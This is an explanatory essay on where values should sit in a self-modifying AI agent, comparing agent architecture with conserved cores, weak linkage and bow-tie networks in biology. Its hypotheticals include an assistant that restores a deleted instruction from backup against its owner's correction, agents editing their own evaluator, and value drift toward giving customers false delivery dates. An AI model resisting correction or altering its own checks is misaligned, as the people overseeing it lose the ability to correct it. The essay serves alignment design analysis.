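# Where values should sit in a self-modifying agent's layered architecture

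## The question: what should stay fixed in an agent that changes itself

A self-modifying agent is a computer program that pursues goals and can change the parts of itself that determine how it will act later. Such programs are older than today's language models. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes EURISKO, a system from the early 1980s that generated, changed and tested its own problem-solving rules, and reports that self-improving agents are now moving from research prototypes into deployed products.

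The same edit can improve an agent's skill and shift its aims. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the risk that an agent that edits its own instructions or retrains itself may drift from its original objective and pursue a stand-in for it. An obvious remedy is to hold the aims fixed and let everything else change. That requires deciding which part of the agent holds the aims and what would count as holding that part fixed.

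### An assistant that rewrites itself

An assistant works for a woman who sells handmade furniture online. It answers her customers, keeps the accounts and orders timber. A language model does the reading and writing, and an ordinary program runs around it. At the start of each session, the program gives the model a prompt (a page of standing instructions) and a folder of notes from earlier sessions. It also lets the model run tools, small programs for jobs such as looking up a delivery slot. One line of the prompt reads "Do not mislead customers." The assistant can write new tools, edit its notes and prompt, and alter the model by starting a training run on past conversations it selects.

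The furniture seller's assistant combines powers that already exist in separate systems. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, the self-description file that comes with a widely used personal assistant, includes the line "This file is yours to evolve." According to *MacAgentBench* (2026), OpenClaw appends that file and six others word for word to the end of the prompt, so any edits become part of the assistant's later instructions. Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026) built a coding agent, described in *Ouroboros*, that rewrites its own tools, prompts and core program. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) retrains the model behind an OpenClaw assistant from its daily conversations, but a separate server runs the training and a judge model does the scoring, and the assistant controls neither.

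The model's *weights* are the numbers in its neural network that training sets. The *scaffold* is everything built around the model: the program, the prompt, the tools, the memory and the workflow that connects them. Ren and colleagues write the agent at time *t* as a pair, (θₜ, Σₜ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the scaffold, which they divide into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The pair excludes the temporary state of the current task, so *self-modification* means a change the agent makes to its own weights or scaffold that outlasts the task. The assistant modifies itself if it writes "this customer complains unless we promise an early date" into the notes it will read next month, but not if it only keeps a customer's name in mind during one conversation.

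An agent can change itself directly, by editing a file, or indirectly, by producing conversations that a training run uses to compute new weights. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) adds another component that an agent might alter, the one that decides which edits to accept. An agent with access to that component can change the standard it uses to judge its next edit.

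*Values*, or goals, are whatever in the agent determines which outcomes it acts to bring about. *Capabilities* are how well it can bring them about. For example, writing an email that calms an angry customer takes capability, but whether the agent refuses to calm her with a false delivery date depends on its values.

Changes to an agent's values are harder to distinguish from other changes when you can see only its behaviour. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes changes to an agent's policy from changes to its utility function. The policy picks the agent's next action from its history so far. The utility function gives each possible history a number, which the agent tries to make large. The paper also notes that, at least for an agent that cannot modify itself, every policy is the best one for some utility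 function. One such function gives a history 1 if the latest action is what the policy would have chosen, and 0 otherwise. So behaviour alone fits more than one account of what an agent values. Suppose the assistant begins to quote delivery dates two weeks too early. Its new scheduling tool may have a bug, or the assistant may have come to care more about closing sales. The emails would look the same in both cases, so the owner would have to repair the tool and see whether the early dates stopped.

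The parts of an agent that stay nearly the same over many rounds of modification are its *core*, and the parts that vary around them are its *periphery*. Both terms describe what happens to the parts, regardless of what anyone intended. In the furniture business, the notes might change hourly, the prompt weekly and the weights twice a year, while the interpreter that runs the assistant's code never changes. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) divides such agents more finely, into five layers. *EvoAgent* (2026) describes an agent whose weights, tool code and improvement procedure stay fixed while its user profile, memory and skills change. This agent's core is large, and much of it has nothing in particular to do with values.

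### Four places where the values could sit

The owner could put the values in a protected module, which holds the goal and which the agent cannot, or has no reason to, rewrite. *Ethics for Self-Improving Machines* (2011) gives the simplest version, an AI divided into a world model, which predicts what actions will do, and a utility function, which ranks the results. She might move her line about customers into a file that the assistant can read but not write, and have the program check every outgoing message against that file. The argument that an agent has no reason to rewrite its goal is that if it judges each change by its present goal, it will normally want to keep that goal. In *why assume agis will optimize for fixed goals*, nostalgebraist describes the view of minds that often accompanies this design, in which one fixed goal directs all the agent's capabilities and nothing the agent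 learns through them can alter it. nostalgebraist doubts that minds have to be like this, since human beings changed their goals often and became very capable anyway.

Values can also be protected without a lock, by putting them in a base that the agent's other abilities depend on, so that tampering with the base breaks many of those abilities. For example, every tool the assistant writes, whether for mail, accounts or timber, might begin by calling one shared routine that works out what the owner would want in each case. The assistant may rewrite that routine, but a careless rewrite would stop forty tools from working, and an assistant that tests its changes would discard it. Biologists call this entrenchment, meaning that a part resists change because many other parts rely on it.

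The values could also sit outside the agent, in an evaluator, the process that scores modified versions and decides which to keep. The owner might keep a few hundred test cases on a machine that the assistant cannot reach, run every proposed version against them, and reject any version that misleads an invented customer. The assistant's internals, including any goals that form there, can then vary as long as its conduct passes the tests. EURISKO depended on something like this, since, as Ren and colleagues recount, its user had to interpret the results and prune the unproductive rules by hand. If the agent can edit the evaluator, the evaluator is part of the agent and the values no longer sit outside it.

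The remaining possibility is that the values have no single place. Goertzel, in *Goals That Grow Back*, argues that a person's honesty is spread across what they notice, which habits feel effortful and what bad consequences they remember from lying, rather than stored in the head as a sentence. In the discussion under *why assume agis will optimize for fixed goals*, one respondent similarly proposes that learning systems in general could have a spread of possible values, weighted differently in different situations and shifting as new ones arrive. The assistant's honesty might consist of the line in the prompt, a note about a customer who once demanded a refund over a broken promise, a tool that checks stock before quoting a date, and a tendency in the weights that no one can locate. If the owner locked only one of these, the assistant's honesty could still change.

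Real agents mix these arrangements. Razzhigaev and colleagues' agent has a written constitution whose first five principles it may not delete or demote, so they act roughly as a protected module written in prose. Its code changes must also go through a review, and it cannot raise its spending limit with its ordinary tools.

### Three things "protected" can mean

If the owner asks whether the assistant's honesty toward customers is protected, she could be asking whether its stored form is unchanged, whether it still guides what the assistant does, or whether she could still correct it if she had got it wrong. People often use "protected" for all three, but one can easily be true without the others.

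The stored form is the easiest to check, because she can compare today's file with last year's, character by character. But the line can stay the same while its influence fades. In *Actual effectiveness*, Yudkowsky considers a self-modifying AI that may not alter the representation of its utility function. He points out that the constant code may mean little unless something also constrains the probabilities that the AI multiplies by those utilities, and any other part that can directly affect its actions.

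For example, suppose the assistant scores a misled customer at −10, an honest sale at +2, and a polite "let me check with the workshop" at 0. If it thinks a promise of delivery by Friday has a one in two chance of proving false, the promise is worth 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 2 = −4, so it checks with the workshop. Then a training run on successful sales makes it more optimistic, and it puts the chance at one in twenty. The promise is now worth 0.05 × (−10) + 0.95 × 2 = 1.4, so it promises Friday, even though its utilities haven't changed. If the optimism is unfounded, the assistant now gives a wrong date to customers it would previously have told the truth.

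A value can also keep steering behaviour after its stored form is gone. The assistant might shorten its prompt to save space, drop the line about misleading customers, and still treat them honestly because its notes, tools and weights all lean that way. Goertzel's test of whether a system really has a value is to delete the sentence stating it and see whether the rest of the mind restores both the sentence and its influence on behaviour. Goertzel thinks most present-day AI systems would restore neither.

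An agent has correctability if the people responsible for it can still find and change its mistaken values. The nearest term in the literature is *corrigible*. MIRI's 2014 announcement of a report on the subject, *New paper*, applies the term to an AI system that cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite default incentives to resist. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) describes corrigible goals as allowing changes that arrive through designated channels. The channel matters because an assistant that accepted new values from anyone who wrote to it would have no protection against customers changing its values.

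Now suppose that the owner's original instructions contained a mistake. She wrote "never tell a customer about a delay until it is certain", and a year later she sees that this leaves people waiting at home for tables that will not come. The line is intact and the assistant follows it faithfully, so its values have stayed fixed in both of the earlier senses. She deletes the line. The assistant works out that without it customers will hear about uncertain delays, which it has been instructed to prevent, so it restores the line from a backup. The more firmly a goal keeps its place and its influence, the harder it can be to remove, even for someone with good reason to remove it. Values with no single place can cause a less visible form of the same problem, because an assistant whose honesty would grow back after an accident might also restore a bad habit that the owner had deliberately removed.

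The owner can also remain able to correct the assistant while everything else changes. The assistant may reword the line every week, and its conduct may loosen with each rewording, while the owner keeps dated copies of the prompt, notes and weights, and a switch that stops the program. She can restore the old version whenever she likes, but she has to notice the change first, and slow changes are easy to miss when each one is reasonable enough by itself.

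### Why biology, and what it leaves open

Living things are the longest-running example of systems that change a great deal while keeping some parts nearly constant. Some processes inside cells have stayed almost the same for hundreds of millions of years, while the bodies built on them diversified into very different animals. The biologists Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart connect the two facts. In their theory, which *Facilitated Variation* summarises, how an organism is built influences how much variation random mutations produce, and what kind, so that small genetic changes have a good chance of being useful. *Beyond the Gene* attributes this partly to the loose links between core processes, which leave room for change. If this is right, a fixed core limits change but also helps make change elsewhere workable. A lineage's capacity to produce heritable variation that selection can use is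 called its *evolvability*, and a similar capacity would be desirable in an agent meant to keep improving without breaking down. The analogy suggests putting the agent's values in the conserved core and letting the rest vary.

But biology primarily conserves mechanisms, and a mechanism can stay the same while its purpose changes. *Animal models and conserved processes* explains Kirschner and Gerhart's idea that novelty arises when organisms put the same conserved processes to different uses, for instance by regulating the genes behind them differently. In the furniture business, the interpreter that runs the assistant's code may survive ten thousand edits untouched, but it would run a dishonest assistant just as well as an honest one. Even the shared routine that works out what the owner wants could stay in place merely because all forty tools rely on it to return an answer in a form they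 can use. They would run equally well on a wrong answer.

A mechanism can be conserved without a goal being conserved, so a biological case is relevant to the design only to the extent that what it conserves also helps determine which outcomes the organism acts to bring about. Evolution also differs from self-modification because animals do not deliberately rewrite their own genomes. Their lineages vary, and variants that leave fewer descendants disappear, which resembles the work of an evaluator more than an agent editing itself. Evolution also has no equivalent of the owner, who has a view of what the agent should value and can correct it.

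## Animal cells: conserved processes and changing regulation

Yeast and human cells both build their internal skeletons partly from the protein actin, and 91% of its amino acids are the same in the two species. Gerhart and Kirschner (2007), in *The Theory of Facilitated Variation*, give this as one sign of how old most of an animal cell is. By their count, 79% of a mouse's genes have sequences that date from before the Cambrian, which began about 540 million years ago and is when most of the main animal groups first appear as fossils. The machinery that copies DNA and makes proteins is about three billion years old, and many of the signals that pass between cells are about one billion. Animals have added some parts since the Cambrian, such as the proteins of bone and hair, but they have mostly reused what they had.

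Animals also have surprisingly few genes. Humans have between 20,000 and 25,000, roughly as many as a sea anemone and only three or four times as many as yeast. Gerhart and Kirschner conclude that animals differ mainly in how they combine and regulate their components. Regulation means whatever determines when, where and how much a cell uses each component. On their account, a mutation alters some piece of regulation, which brings old components together in a new place, at a new time or in new amounts. The new combination builds a trait, on which natural selection acts.

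Most changes to the working parts of the core's proteins harm or kill the animals that carry them, and purifying selection removes them, so a large part of the genome is closed to useful mutation. Kirschner and Gerhart argued in a 1998 article, "Evolvability", that the core has nevertheless sped evolution up rather than slowed it down, because its processes have properties that make changes elsewhere less likely to be fatal. In an interview about the article with Sridhar (2025, *Revisiting Kirschner & Gerhart 1998*), Kirschner compared animals with machines. Swapping a computer's wires at random will almost certainly break it, whereas animals survive many random changes to their genes. Every intermediate form on the way to a new trait has to be an animal that lives and breeds.

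### Signals that carry little information

One of these properties is *weak linkage*. Two processes are linked when a signal from one affects the other, and the linkage is weak when the signal does not have to fit the response chemically or contain instructions for it.

The simplest cases are switch proteins, which flip between an active and an inactive shape by themselves and spend most of their time inactive. A regulating molecule that binds more tightly to the active shape keeps the protein active longer. If a protein is active 1% of the time, its odds of being active are 1 to 99. A regulator that multiplies those odds by 100 makes them 100 to 99, so the protein is active about half the time. The regulator binds away from the part of the protein that does the work, so the regulator's shape hardly matters to that work. Evolution can therefore replace one regulator with another without changing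 the part that does the work.

Much larger responses can work the same way. In 1924 Spemann and Mangold described the organiser, a small group of cells in the vertebrate embryo that causes nearby cells to develop into the central nervous system. The nearby cells can already make a nervous system, but a signal that they both secrete and receive stops them. The organiser secretes a few inhibitors that block this signal and never bind to the cells themselves, so it doesn't have to send the detailed instructions that biologists had assumed were needed. A mutation that moves or strengthens the blocker can therefore change where the nervous system forms, or how much of it forms, without changing the process that builds it.

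The trigger for a process can change completely while the process stays the same. In some fish and reptiles, temperature or crowding determines whether an embryo becomes male or female, while in other vertebrates the chromosomes do. Gerhart and Kirschner report that the underlying mechanisms are nevertheless similar in all of them.

### Compartments and spare parts

Signals this simple could easily set off the wrong process in the wrong place. Compartmentation reduces that danger. Midway through development, an insect embryo consists of about 100 small regions and a vertebrate embryo of perhaps 200. The cells in each region switch on one or a few *selector genes*, which determine what other genes those cells will use.

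In the backbone, for example, every vertebra contains bone-forming cells, but those in the chest also make ribs, while those in the neck do not. Biologists used transplant experiments to trace the difference to the region where the cells arose and the selector genes active there. Because each region is regulated separately, a mutation can alter the ribs without changing the neck. The map of regions hardly varies within a major animal group, although the eggs that produce it and the adults that develop from it vary a great deal. Some biologists compare this pattern to a bow tie.

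Redundancy also makes change safer. *Towards an engineering theory of evolution* gives duplicated genes as one example. When a copying error leaves an animal with two copies of a gene, one can keep doing the old job while the other accumulates mutations, most of them useless but a few valuable. The old function survives even though neither copy has any special protection. Repeated body parts such as teeth offer the same freedom, since some can specialise in grinding while others keep cutting.

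### Nerves and blood vessels that find their way

Exploratory processes generate many variants, most of which disappear, and local conditions determine which ones stay. This is how cells arrange their microtubules, the stiff fibres that support them and serve as tracks. The fibres grow from a central point in random directions and soon shrink back unless a tip meets something that stabilises it. To get a different layout, a cell only has to place the stabilisers elsewhere.

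The evolution of wings shows why this matters for larger changes. Suppose that mutations in the ancestors of bats lengthened the bones of the forelimb. The longer bones would be of little use without muscles, nerves and a blood supply, and separate mutations would be very unlikely to provide all of them at once. Gerhart and Kirschner explain that a change in the bones alone can produce a working limb, because the other tissues adjust to the bones as the limb develops. Muscle precursors migrate into the growing limb from the trunk and arrange themselves by signals from the skin and bone, wherever those are. Nerve fibres then grow out from the nerve cord in excess. Those that run into a muscle receive a protein that stabilises them, and the rest shrink back. Cells that are short of oxygen secrete signals that make nearby blood vessels grow towards them.

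This property comes closer than any other in the theory to conserving a goal. Blood vessel growth brings oxygen to tissue that lacks it, even in a limb of a shape that no earlier animal had. But the process responds only to a local shortage. Kirschner points out in the interview with Sridhar that blood vessels will also grow to supply a tumour, which helps the tumour kill the animal. The animal has inherited a reliable response to low oxygen, but whether that response benefits it depends on which cells are short of oxygen.

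Gerhart and Kirschner ask whether their theory is testable or only an explanation after the fact. Some of their best evidence comes from the finches of the Galápagos Islands, where one species has a heavy beak and another a small one. Clifford Tabin's group found that the tissue that forms the beak makes a signalling protein called Bmp earlier and in larger amounts in the heavy-beaked species. When the group added Bmp to the same tissue in chicken embryos, the chicks grew deep, broad beaks whose parts fitted each other and the head. One signal can therefore reshape a whole beak coherently, so evolution may not have had to match many small changes in the upper beak, lower beak, skull and muscles. Raising the level of a second protein, calmodulin, made the beaks longer. Kirschner (2013), in *Beyond Darwin*, adds that mutations could strengthen the Bmp signal in many ways, such as changing how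 much Bmp cells secrete or how many receptors they have for it. The experiments do not show which mutations the finches' ancestors had, and the theory covers much more than beaks.

### Did evolvability evolve, or is it a by-product?

Natural selection favours what helps an organism now. A mutation that only makes future adaptation easier gives its carrier no advantage, so it should disappear by chance, or through selection if it harms its carrier. Selection between lineages could favour it in principle, but many biologists think such selection is too weak to matter. On this view, evolvability is real but did not arise because selection favoured it.

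Gerhart and Kirschner accept much of this. They think that adaptable, loosely linked processes spread because they kept individual animals alive in changing conditions, and that easier evolution was a by-product. In *Beyond Darwin*, Kirschner adds two other possibilities. One is that bodies that tolerate variation let more of it build up in a population, where selection can later act on it. The other is that the lineages that varied most readily filled the empty habitats after mass extinctions, so that today's animals descend from them. Kirschner says traditional evolutionary biologists are most afraid of this last idea.

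In *Facilitated Variation* (2008), Merav Parter, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon used computer simulations to look for conditions that would favour evolvability. They evolved small logic circuits with four inputs, *x*, *y*, *w* and *z*, and one output. A string of bits encoded each circuit's wiring, and a circuit's fitness was the fraction of input combinations it answered correctly. In some runs the target was always (*x* XOR *y*) OR (*w* XOR *z*), which is true if *x* and *y* differ or if *w* and *z* differ. In other runs the target switched every 20 generations to a close relative, such as (*x* EQ *y*) OR (*w* XOR *z*), where EQ is true if its two inputs are the same. That switch changes the right answer for 8 of the 16 input combinations, but both targets have the same kinds of subgoal, which are to compare each pair of inputs and combine the results.

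Within a few thousand generations, the circuits with changing targets could adapt to each new target with only one or two mutations, often in a single generation. Circuits that had evolved under a constant target needed about five times as many mutations and a dozen times as many generations. Simulated RNA molecules, whose target was a folded shape, showed similar effects.

The more interesting test used targets that were new to both populations. The team mixed the two kinds of circuit in equal numbers and let them compete. When the new target combined familiar subgoals in a new way, descendants of the population evolved under changing targets took over in about 75% of circuit runs and 68% of RNA runs. When one subgoal was new, they still took over in about 70% of circuit runs but had no clear advantage in the RNA runs. On random targets, neither side did better. So the circuits had become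 good at adapting only to one family of problems. *How evolution learns to generalise* develops this comparison with machine learning, in which a system generalises if it does well on cases not in its training data.

The circuits with this readiness usually contained more gates than their current target required. Once the target stopped changing, even slight selection for smaller circuits destroyed most of the readiness within a few tens of generations. Gerhart and Kirschner expect the properties they describe to increase the genetic variation in a population, but the populations with changing targets had less genetic variation than the others.

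The goals in these simulations were part of the scoring procedure, which the researchers controlled. The circuits had no goals of their own, but they retained an internal structure suited to past targets. A self-modifying agent whose evaluator always applies the same test, with a bonus for compact code, might likewise lose the structure that made it easy to improve.

*Experimental evolution of evolvability* (Barnett, Meister and Rainey, 2025) describes an experiment in which lineages of bacteria competed. *Pseudomonas fluorescens* can mutate between a form that makes cellulose and builds a mat on the surface of its liquid, and a form that makes no cellulose and colonises the mat. Each lineage had to produce the other form by a new mutation, within six days in one direction and three in the other. The researchers then started the next round from a single colony of the new form. They replaced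 any lineage that failed with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor. They ran four populations of eight lineages each.

One population died out after a mass extinction at the 48th switch. In two others, lineages with broken DNA repair took over, and their mutation rates rose 300-fold and 350-fold across the genome. The remaining population went through 80 switches and evolved a more precise solution. The researchers identified 548 mutations in 84 genes, but a single regulatory gene came to account for 306 of the 520 changes of form. In 186 of those, the bacteria had gained or lost copies of one seven-letter stretch of DNA.

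Cells read a gene in groups of three letters, so one extra copy of a seven-letter stretch garbles everything after it and disables the gene. Losing that copy repairs the gene, and so does gaining two more, because 21 extra letters make seven complete groups. Repeated stretches also make the copying machinery slip more often, so each added copy makes further gains and losses more likely. In bacteria with six copies, the gene mutated this way more than 10,000 times as often as it did in the ancestor, while mutation rates elsewhere did not rise. As these repeats spread, extinctions fell from 26% to 10% per switch. When the researchers restarted 32 lineages from one of these bacteria, with smaller populations and only a day for each switch, the survivors ended with an average of eight extra copies, and some had 16.

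The experiment counters the objection that evolvability brings no immediate benefit. Each mutation that led to the repeats was immediately useful because it produced the form the bacteria needed then. But lineages reached that form by different mutations. Some made the next switch easier, while others led to dead ends. Selection between lineages then favoured those that could switch again. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* presents the result as proof that evolvability is more than a by-product.

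Barnett and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that selection can produce evolvability, but it doesn't show that selection did so in animals. They describe their regime as contrived, because they strictly enforced the death and replacement of lineages. They expect similar conditions mainly where disease-causing bacteria face a host's immune system, and such bacteria do carry many repeats of this kind. Faster switching between two existing forms is also far more limited than a body plan's capacity to turn a forelimb into a wing. For the core processes of animal cells, the by-product explanation still seems at least as plausible as selection for evolvability.

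### Erden's proposals for AI

However animals acquired weak linkage, the designer of an artificial system can build it in deliberately. Zeki Doruk Erden, an AI researcher in Lausanne, recommends doing so in several papers, some written with Boi Faltings. In *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, Erden and Faltings (2025) compare today's machine learning with the Modern Synthesis, the dominant twentieth-century theory of evolution. The Modern Synthesis explained change through genes and selection and said little about how bodies develop. In their view, both treat adaptation as the gradual optimisation of something whose internal structure does not matter.

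Erden and Faltings (2025), in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, find two main faults in neural networks. People cannot understand their internal structure, and new training destroys what they learned before. They attribute the second fault to the way training works. Each step adjusts the weights to reduce the average error on the current data, so if those data contain nothing from an earlier task, nothing preserves the weights that task depended on.

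The proposed remedy follows the biology closely. A system would learn separate core processes, connect them by simple signals, and, where possible, learn new tasks by changing a higher level that determines which processes to activate. For example, the furniture seller's assistant could learn to deal with a new timber merchant by calling its existing routines for comparing prices and placing orders in a different sequence, without relearning either. If changing the higher level was not enough, the system would grow new parts locally, by variation and selection, and leave the old ones intact. Erden and Faltings cite small systems that work partly this way and concede that some of them had problems of size.

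All of this concerns capabilities, since the core processes that Erden and Faltings want to preserve are ways of perceiving and patterns of behaviour. Goals come up mainly in their discussion of planning, where they want a system to be able to pursue an entirely new goal with the knowledge it already has, which requires the goal to be easy to replace. *On the Parallels* does not discuss how to keep an agent's values from changing. Erden (2025) comes closer in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, warning that incomprehensible AI could become an existential risk. A readable structure would make it easier for an agent's owner to find and correct a mistaken value, but it would not keep a good value in place.

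The comparison with biology also raises a difficulty for putting values in a conserved core. Erden and Faltings recall an experiment in which biologists altered the regulation of eye development in fruit flies and got fairly complete eye-like structures on the wings. The process that builds an eye worked well enough, but the changed regulation put the result where the fly couldn't use it. In animals, the conserved core supplies abilities, and the more changeable regulation determines what the animal does with them. An assistant built on a language model with fixed weights has a similar division, because a few words in its prompt can call up elaborate behaviour that the weights already make possible. The line "Do not mislead customers" is part of the regulation, where a short edit can have a large effect. Moving it into the core would go against the pattern in animal cells, so the assistant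 would need some other reason to keep it there.

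## Metabolism and the genetic code: networks with a narrow shared middle

One reason to place a value in the core might be that everything else passes through it, so the value can affect everything else. Many biological networks have a similar structure, called a *bow-tie network*, in which many inputs are converted into a few shared intermediates, and many outputs are made from those. The narrow middle layer is called the *waist*.

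Metabolism is the standard example. A bacterium can live on many foods, but it breaks them down into about twelve small molecules, called precursors, and builds its amino acids, its fats and the units of its DNA from these. It also relies on a few carriers that move things between reactions, such as ATP, which carries energy, and NADH, which carries hydrogen and electrons. Tanaka, Csete and Doyle (2005), in *Highly optimised global organisation of metabolic networks*, found this structure in the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* by sorting a table of its reactions. The carriers and precursors appear throughout the table, while most other molecules belong to a single group of reactions.

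The middle is also very old. *Coherence, transformation, and breakdown in living systems* traces the middle's reactions to the last common ancestor of all living things and calls them essentially invariant. That is a little too strong, because glycolysis, the main route for breaking down glucose, is nearly universal only in its second half. Organisms carry out the first half in several ways.

The genetic code is another shared middle. A cell copies a gene into messenger RNA, and a molecular machine called the ribosome reads the copy three letters at a time. With four letters there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible triplets, or *codons*. In the standard code, 61 of them stand for the 20 amino acids that make up proteins, and the other three mean "stop". Molecules called transfer RNAs match codons to amino acids by pairing with a codon at one end and carrying an amino acid at the other. Genes and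 proteins are extremely diverse, but the code and the machinery that connect them are highly conserved, as Doyle and Csete (2011) point out in *Architecture, constraints, and behavior*.

### What a shared middle buys, and what it costs

In *Bow ties, metabolism and disease*, Csete and Doyle (2004) argue that structures like this balance efficiency, robustness and evolvability, but that this makes them fragile in predictable ways. To see the gain in efficiency, suppose a bacterium can eat 50 nutrients and has to make 100 products. With a separate pathway for every pair, it would need 5,000 pathways, but with a shared middle it needs 50 leading in and 100 leading out. Tanaka and colleagues conclude that without shared intermediates a cell would need a vastly larger genome, vastly more complex enzymes, or both.

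Sharing also makes change easier. A bacterium that acquires the enzymes to turn a new sugar into one of the precursors can immediately use that sugar for everything it already makes from the precursor. Doyle and Csete call such arrangements "constraints that deconstrain" and illustrate them with clothes. If someone owns ten garments of each of ten kinds, and each kind has its own place on the body, the 100 garments make 10¹⁰ possible outfits, and one more coat adds another billion. Without assigned places, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, more than 10³⁰, but nearly all would be useless heaps. As with weak linkage in animal cells, a new part only has to fit a simple connection.

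The drawback is that disturbances in the middle spread. Metabolism tolerates large swings in nutrients and products, but according to Tanaka and colleagues, relatively small fluctuations in ATP are lethal. Cells partly offset this danger by regulating ATP tightly.

Some waists are less delicate. *Network analyses based on comprehensive molecular interaction maps reveal robust control structures* examined the signalling pathways that yeast uses under stress. Yeast could not tolerate more than ten copies of 9.2% of the genes associated with the waist (7 of 76), compared with 4.1% of other genes. The difference was small enough to be chance. The test only added copies of each gene, so it does not show how much harm removing one would do.

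Even the width of the middle depends on how biologists define it. *Global connectivity in genome-scale metabolic networks revealed by comprehensive FBA-based pathway analysis* counts a molecule as central if the gut bacterium *E. coli* can both make it from pyruvate, one of the precursors, and turn it back into pyruvate. That definition puts 748 of the network's 1,713 carbon-containing molecules in the centre. The middle narrows to about twelve molecules only when biologists define it as the point where the breakdown of food ends and the building of products begins.

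### A simulation in which a waist evolves

Most simulations of evolving networks produce dense connections and no narrow waist. In *Evolution of Bow-Tie Architectures in Biology* (2015), Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues looked for conditions in which a waist would evolve without being built in. Uri Alon, a coauthor, had earlier helped evolve logic circuits under changing targets.

Their networks consist of layers of nodes, and each node sends signals to nodes in the next layer. A number gives the strength of each link. The links between two neighbouring layers form a matrix, or grid of numbers, and multiplying all the matrices together gives the effect of the whole network on any input. The researchers chose a goal matrix, **G**, which specifies the output they wanted for every input. They then scored each network by its distance from that goal:

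F = −‖A⁽ᴸ⁾ … A⁽²⁾A⁽¹⁾ − G‖

Here A⁽¹⁾ to A⁽ᴸ⁾ are the network's matrices in order, and the double bars stand for the sum of squared differences between the two grids. A perfect network scores 0, and one with a single entry off by 2 scores −4.

Suppose that three sugars go in, three products come out, and the goal is the grid on the left:

```
|  1    2    3 |     | 1 |
|  2    4    6 |  =  | 2 |  ×  | 1   2   3 |
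|  5   10   15 |     | 5 |
```

The second row is twice the first, and the third row is five times the first. The *rank* of a matrix is the number of its independent rows, meaning rows you cannot get by scaling and adding the others. The rank here is 1, although a matrix of this size could have a rank of 3, so the matrix is rank-deficient.

Any rank-one matrix equals a column times a row, as on the right, which describes a network with a single node in the middle. The node adds up the sugars, counting the second double and the third triple. The three products are then 1, 2 and 5 times the total. Four units of the first sugar and one of the second give a total of 6, as do two units of the third, so both meals produce outputs of 6, 12 and 30. The nodes after the middle one receive only the total, so they have no information about which meal produced it, but this goal doesn't require that information.

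A network without a waist can also score 0, by passing each sugar unchanged to a separate middle node and doing all the mixing in the second step. This takes 12 links instead of 6, but the formula does not count links or nodes. Most of the possible solutions have no waist. If the goal had rank 3, no solution would have one, because a network's rank cannot exceed the number of nodes in its narrowest layer.

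Whether evolution found the narrow solution depended largely on how mutations worked. In some runs, a mutation multiplied a link's strength by a random number close to 1. In others, it added a random number. Multiplying a link of strength 0.01 by 1.1 gives 0.011, whereas adding 0.1 gives 0.11. Under multiplication, weak links therefore tend to stay weak, and a link of exactly zero stays at zero. Friedlander and colleagues consider multiplication more realistic because biological mutations weaken existing interactions more often than they create new ones.

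In one set of simulations, the team ran networks with five layers of six nodes at least 700 times for each goal. They counted a node as active if removing it changed the score by more than 0.1%. When the goal was rank-deficient, the waist shrank to the minimum, the rank of the goal, in about 80% of runs with multiplicative mutations, but stayed wider than that in 94% to 97% of runs with additive mutations. When the goal had full rank, every layer kept all six nodes with either kind of mutation.

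Most runs still reached the minimum when the researchers added noise of up to about 1% to the goal, so the goal does not have to be exactly rank-deficient. The result also holds, more weakly, for networks whose nodes do more than add up their inputs. The researchers evolved networks to report whether four pixels showed something on the left, on the right, on both sides or on either side. The first two answers determine the other two, so two nodes are enough. A layer with only two active nodes appeared in 75% of runs with multiplication and 45% with addition.

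No network in these simulations scored better for having a waist, so a bow tie can arise even when it brings no advantage. This is compatible with Csete and Doyle, who describe what the structure does for an organism that has it, since an organism might well get a waist from the bias in its mutations and then benefit from it. *Resource constrained flux balance analysis predicts selective pressure on the global structure* offers a different origin, in which the waist arises because it is useful. In its small model of metabolism, a shared pathway outperforms a streamlined network when nutrients keep changing and the cell has limited resources for switching between them.

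### The goal is in the scoring

The simulation does not support putting an agent's values in a waist. Although the waist forms in response to a goal, the goal stayed in the scoring formula, outside the networks, as it did with the logic circuits. The waist reflects the structure of the goal. Its width matches the number of independent features that the outputs depend on, and the team found that other details of the goal made no difference to the waist's width or position.

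In the three-sugar example, locking the middle node and everything before it would not prevent the goal from being reversed. If the goal is replaced with its exact opposite, every 15 becomes −15. The new goal also has rank 1, and the same middle node can serve it with the same incoming links. Only the outgoing links have to change, from 1, 2 and 5 to −1, −2 and −5.

For the furniture seller's assistant, the scoring formula corresponds to the test cases that the owner keeps on a separate machine. Suppose after many rounds of self-modification, all the assistant's tools depend on one number, an estimate of how much a customer wants a table. One version of the assistant might use that number to decide whom to call first when a delivery is late, while another might use it to decide who will put up with a false delivery date. Protecting the estimate would protect something both versions need.

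A waist can also discard information that a value needs. The middle node in the example removes the difference between two meals because the goal never depends on it. If the owner's tests never depend on whether a promise was true, an assistant that evolved in the same way could lose the distinction between true and false promises in the middle, and no later tool could restore it. She could expect the waist to preserve that distinction only if her tests included honesty.

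### When outsiders use the shared middle

Any gene written in the standard code can work in almost any cell. This lets bacteria pick up useful genes from other species, but it also helps viruses. When a virus gets its genes into a cell, the ribosomes read them like any others and produce the parts of new viruses. *Genetic Code-Locking Confers Stable Virus Resistance to a Recoded Organism* (Zürcher, Dickson and colleagues, 2025) traces both effects to the near-universality of the code.

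Doyle and Csete regard this kind of hijacking as the greatest weakness of a universal waist. Predators exploit the same weakness in metabolism, since they can build their own bodies from the molecules of their prey. Doyle and Csete also cite addiction, in which a drug takes over the dopamine signals that many kinds of reward share.

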